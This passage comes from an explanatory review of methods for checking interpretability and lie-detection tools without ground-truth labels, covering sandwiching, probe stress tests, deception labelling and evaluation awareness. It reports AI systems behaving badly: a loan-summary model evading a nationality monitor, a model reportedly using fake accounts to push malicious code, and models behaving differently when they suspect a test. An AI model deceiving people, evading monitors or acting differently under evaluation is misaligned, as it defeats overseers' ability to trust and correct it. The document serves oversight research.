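Bazzani and Mossing also built tests in which they knew what a good description should reveal. In one group of tests, Qwen3-8B processed a document, and the description had to convey when the author was writing, or the author's age or native language. Qwen could usually name these more accurately from the descriptions than from the document, so the descriptions revealed information that it did not readily report. In another test, the description had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

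Results on every test improved during the first 100 steps of training. By step 500, descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction was still improving. Results on the author's age and on misleading hints did not change with longer training. Lek and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy, as unsupported claims and writing defects tended to increase while reconstruction improved.

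An overseer therefore can't use the reconstruction score to decide when to stop. She needs test cases with known answers, which become harder to build as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the historical period and native language much better than Qwen just by reading the documents, so a description has little hidden knowledge to reveal. Bazzani and Mossing would have to find new properties that the stronger model represents but cannot report.

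### Confirming a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using descriptions to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means. They give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which they found were more often true. Recurrence is easy to measure, but a verbalizer with a fixed bias could repeat a false claim at every token.

A stronger check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. When Claude was about to finish a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, they changed "rewarded"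 to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but point out that it doesn't establish that the activation was a belief about rewards. Adding the difference may have worked like adding a sentence to the prompt.

The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Anthropic, they showed signs of this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should affect it. Making prompts more realistic generally lowered the measured rate, and steering the model towards awareness of testing raised it. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only tracked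 how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way.

They conclude that independent checks are missing where the tool is most needed, as with hidden goals. This warning is fair but somewhat too pessimistic, because a description of a hidden goal usually implies something about the model's behaviour. An overseer can test that implication without having seen the goal, though she can't test a claim that implies nothing about what the model does.

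Suppose the model answers "yes" when asked whether a contract permits a sale, and the description suggests that it said yes because the user wanted to sell. The overseer can delete the user's remark about wanting to sell and ask again. If the answer changes to "no", she has confirmed an improper influence without knowing what the contract permits. But she might have thought of this test just from reading the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study by Karvonen and others, in which descriptions of activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

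If the description instead mentions a standard clause that allows sales, and deleting the clause changes the answer, she has confirmed that the model relied on the clause. As with patching, she still doesn't know whether the model read the clause correctly.

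## Testing a tool when no answers are available

An overseer can fit some probes, or read a description of the model's activations, without any labels. But she needs some reason to believe the results for her 800 hard answers before she acts on them, and her 200 checked answers come from easier questions. The usual workaround is to test the tool on other questions whose answers somebody knows.

### Sandwiching

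Researchers call this kind of test sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the people using the tool and that of the experts who mark the results. For a tool meant to check answers about contracts, it could work like this:

1. Lawyers settle the right answers to a set of contract questions that the model has also answered.
2. The researchers hide the lawyers' answers from the tool and from a group of people with no legal training.
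3. The group uses the tool to judge which of the model's answers are right.
4. The researchers compare the group's verdicts with the lawyers' answers, and with the verdicts of a similar group that had no tool.

Suppose the group is right 80 per cent of the time with the tool and 60 per cent without it. The overseer can expect a similar benefit on questions that no lawyer can settle only by assuming that those questions resemble the test questions in every way that affects the tool. The hidden answers can't confirm this assumption, because they cover only the test questions.

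One unavoidable difference is that the experts must be able to answer the test questions, so the test can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share. Sandwiching can therefore expose a human simulator only if the simulated human knows less than the experts. A tool that predicts what a good lawyer would believe will get full marks, although one that predicts what a layperson would believe will do badly.

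The answers also have to stay hidden throughout the test. Canavan and colleagues didn't use labels to fit their label-free probes, but they used some to choose the layer and orientation. Their scores therefore benefit slightly from information that an overseer without labels wouldn't have.

### When something stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues suspected that standard test data make tools look better than they are. In February 2026 they published stress tests that used data with prominent distractions, lopsided training sets, or questions with no right answer. They tested label-free probes, prompting methods such as bootstrapping, and an easy-to-hard probe fitted on statements that one number is larger than another. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which answered without written reasoning.

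In one group of tests, the model had to say which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was more correct. The researchers then added a distraction that had nothing to do with correctness:

| Distraction | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution, chosen at random | Accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Accuracy stays within 5 points |
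| One solution is in the past or future tense | Accuracy stays within 2 points |

A 10-point fall in accuracy means the distraction affected many more than a tenth of the problems, because a method that always follows the professor is still right half the time. For example, a method that normally gets 80 per cent right drops to 70 per cent if it follows the professor on a third of the problems.

The results were worse with naturally occurring distractions. The researchers used political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, with the two labels unrelated to each other. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the researchers prompted for it, but nearly every method still tracked leaning more closely than correctness when they prompted for correctness. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness,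 even when the researchers prompted for sexual explicitness.

Missing knowledge may explain part of the failure on political statements. The wording usually reveals a speaker's politics, but an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether an obscure claim about a state budget is true. Even so, an overseer would want the tool to give such claims uncertain scores rather than sort them by party.

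### Lopsided training data

Overseers often look for rare events, so most of their examples will be harmless. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini. In the malicious ones, the model downloaded and ran dummy malware while appearing to do an ordinary task. In the training data, 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences were safe.

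With 99 or 100 per cent safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model, a strong result for a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers. The imbalance did not affect it because it never used the unbalanced data. On the smaller model it scored only 0.67, whereas a label-free probe fitted on balanced data could reach 0.75.

Even 0.87 would leave an overseer with many false alarms to check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that catches 80 of the malicious sequences would also flag about 2,240 safe ones, so only one alarm in 29 would be real.

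The commands also contained an accidental clue. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a tool could have gained some accuracy by recognizing that model's style. In their post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data partly to another irrelevant feature, the length of the answer.

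On the mathematics problems, probes trained with contrast-consistent search or the principal-component method got significantly worse when every training solution was correct. This was expected, because the subtraction step in both methods should then remove the information about truth. The same should happen when every solution is incorrect, but those probes unexpectedly did at least as well as probes trained on balanced data.

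One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions differ more in how wrong they look to the model. The subtraction removes only the average, so a probe could still find some of that variation. The experiment didn't test this explanation. An overseer who doesn't know whether most of her answers are right or wrong also can't tell whether to expect the good result or the bad one.

### Confidence about questions with no right answer

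For the mixture of mathematics solutions and political value statements, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from within the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

The two subjects count equally in the total. Three invented cases show how the measure behaves:

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
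|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 0 | All 0.5 | 1 |
| Half 1, half 0 | Half 1, half 0 | 0.5 |
| All 1 | All 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the result an overseer wants. In the middle row, the tool is as confident about politics as about arithmetic. In the bottom row, it has only learned to tell the two subjects apart.

None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Contrast-consistent search separated the examples by subject. Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well but ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. An overseer who had checked bootstrapping only on mathematics would have had good reason to trust it and no sign of how it classified the political answers.

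### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that labels on easy questions could make up for the weaknesses of label-free methods. They fitted one probe to both minimize the consistency loss on hard questions and match the correct labels on easy ones. The hard questions should show which features are present, and the easy labels should rule out those unrelated to truth.

They also combined 128 or 256 candidate probes, in case at least one of them tracked truth. One method weighted each probe in proportion to e^(10 × AUROC), with the AUROC measured on labeled easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. The other method used no labels. It added the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the current combination on more than half of the examples. This second method can't reduce the influence of a distraction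 that most candidates share, so if most of them follow political leaning, the combination will too.

On the political statements, combinations of principal components were the only methods that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. But they did not avoid the distraction in the news comments, and neither remedy was reliable across the tests.

The study left out fine-tuning and training on a weaker model's labels, both of which an overseer might try. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. They suggest rebalancing lopsided data with rough labels from the model itself, but those labels could follow a distraction too.

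### Failures that nobody notices

The researchers had the answers, so they knew that the tools had failed in these tests. An overseer with only the political statements would have seen scores that sorted the statements neatly into two groups. Reading a few from each group might have revealed that the groups were left and right. But Canavan and colleagues also worry about features that people can't detect. If a tool sorted statements by one of those features, its scores would look the same as if the tool worked, which is what they mean by a silent failure.

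They recommend that developers test new methods on data with the difficulties they expect in use. This is sensible, but such tests are better for ruling tools out than for approving them. If a tool tracks politics when asked for facts, the overseer should take that fault seriously in any setting. Passing shows only that the tool avoided the distractions the testers thought to include, a limitation that Canavan and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests.

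They also assumed that the model would not deliberately interfere with the tool. Testing a tool against a model that does interfere is even harder, because it requires examples of deception.

### Why deception is hard to label

In a sandwiching test, lawyers can settle what a contract means. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody can yet label examples of strategic deception with confidence. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To label an example, people have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and they can't tell either from its answer.

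A misleading answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. A dog that wants to play might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. It could be trying to fool its owner, or it could have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or just have learned to write harsher summaries for some applicants.

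A model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all was well, but it also described its straight posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would count the reply as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real applications. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so this doesn't show what Gemini represented while it was playing the agent.

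A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. When the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen once it was told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. Many test sets, including the role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues, label a statement as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in another context, but this works only if the model's belief is the same in both contexts.

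Labels that don't separate role-play from strategic deception could make an overseer choose the wrong detector. Suppose a test set contains 100 examples labelled as deception, of which 80 are role-play and 20 are strategic. A detector that catches all the role-play and nothing else scores 80 per cent, while one that catches only the 20 strategic examples scores 20 per cent.

This argument shows that existing detectors' scores are weak evidence that they work on strategic deception, not that they fail on it. It also matters less to an overseer who only wants to know which answers are correct, because a wrong answer about a contract is wrong whether the model is mistaken, playing a role or scheming. An overseer who wants to predict what the model will do when nobody is checking does need to know its intent.

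### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient.

The most practical approach is to ignore the motive and look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model itself represents as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did this with FIBS, and it worked well on AI agents whose actions were on record. A model can also deceive with true statements, but an overseer can then ask a direct follow-up question that is hard to answer without lying. The method still requires knowing what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs remain a problem.

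Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, they can confidently label it deceptive. But if they count everything else as honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model plans without writing it down. A detector could then score perfectly just by recognizing when a model writes about deceiving. The approach is also becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests, that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

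Researchers could also create a belief by fine-tuning a model, for example on invented documents that all state the same false fact, and then train the model to deny it. But the fine-tuning doesn't always implant the belief, and researchers can't check by asking a model that has been trained to deny it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that show up in other behaviour. If a model adjusts its advice to suit a woman while denying any opinion about the user's sex, the advice is evidence that it believes the user is a woman.

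Studying deception "in the wild", where models work as agents, is also attractive because it gives researchers actions to examine, and there has been more to study since 2025. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This is much harder to dismiss as a reflex than a false sentence in a chat, but whether it counts as deception or play-acting depends partly on whether the model took the developer to be real.

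The last workaround is to fit a detector on simple lies and hope that it also catches strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody could show that it does, and a company is unlikely to delay a product because of a warning from an unproven detector.

They also propose a test that avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. The researchers then give one player the lie detector. If that player wins 240 of 400 games, chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Like accuracy estimates from complementary labels, this test measures a tool's average value without showing which of its verdicts are right.

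The detector could still succeed without recognizing lies. In a game such as Werewolf, certain roles have to lie, so it might learn to recognize the role instead. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the detector on different games. They also found that models might struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning, and an opponent who could read that reasoning wouldn't need a detector.

### Censored models as a test case

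*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models that give false answers even though no researcher trained them to. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often refuse questions about these subjects or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge.

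The researchers could get the answers from outside. They built the test as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 censored topics.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.
3. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answered every question 20 times. The researchers split its answers into separate facts and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash.

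This produced more than 1,500 reference facts. They are weak labels because they come from language models, and any mistake that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini share would remain in them. But the events are well documented, so an overseer could check any fact she doubted.

Several methods got the models to reveal many more of the facts, though none eliminated false answers. When the researchers asked the smaller Qwen model each question ten times, it revealed 26 per cent of the facts. After fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects, it revealed 73 per cent. The training data did not mention the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model. Two prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. One put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the prompt, and the other removed the usual chat format.

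Some of these methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. The difference matters for explaining the model's behaviour, but an overseer who only wanted the facts could use either kind of method.

The study is also a rare direct test of whether results carry over from artificial models to natural ones. In earlier experiments on models trained to keep secrets, researchers had succeeded by writing the start of the user's next message and letting the model finish it. On both Qwen models, this method made the answers less honest than using no method, so an overseer who relied on the earlier experiments could have made things worse.

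For lie detection, the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This self-classification did almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes fitted on simple facts did nearly as well as self-classification on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. The researchers had left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, so the remaining cases were probably easier than average.

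Casademunt and colleagues suggest that good lie detectors may make ground truth unnecessary for future honesty training, but they needed 1,500 facts to identify the good ones. Their labels also show only that an answer is false and that the model knows enough to give a better one. Censorship could well be what Smith and colleagues call a reflex, so a detector that passes this test may still miss a model that lies for a purpose of its own.

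### When the model suspects a test

All these tests depend on the model behaving in use as it does when tested. That assumption is getting weaker. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on AISI's findings, states that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken a safety estimate. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test cases. If the cases are typical of real use, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion. From those 40 alone, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7 per cent of the time. Even this assumes that the 40 are typical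 and that the model mentioned a test whenever it suspected one.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is a model recognizing a test, from evaluation invariance, which is a model behaving the same whether or not it suspects a test. An invariant model could suspect every test without making the results misleading.

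There is some evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, a judge model linked this awareness to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The tools behind the 43 per cent figure also need validating, but nobody has labels for what the model actually suspected.

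According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because their training improved or because they recognized the test. Better scores alone can't settle the question, since either cause would produce them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

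Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described test scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use. The 96 per cent figure, from a newer model eight months later, suggests that this success may not last.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, partly so that they can steer its activations during a test. They could suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. If it does, the ordinary test was probably too favourable, unless the steering damaged the model. If nothing changes, the model may behave the same whether or not it represents being tested, or the steering may have failed to suppress that representation. Researchers can label which prompts were tests, but they have no labels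 for whether the model represented a given prompt as a test.

Evaluation awareness probably matters little for a tool that ranks mathematics solutions somebody else wrote, but it matters much more for a tool meant to detect lying or deliberate underperformance, because a model that behaves well in tests gives the tool nothing to detect. The overseer could mix her 200 checkable questions with the other 800, in the same format, so they don't look like a test. But a capable model might still notice which answers she could easily check.
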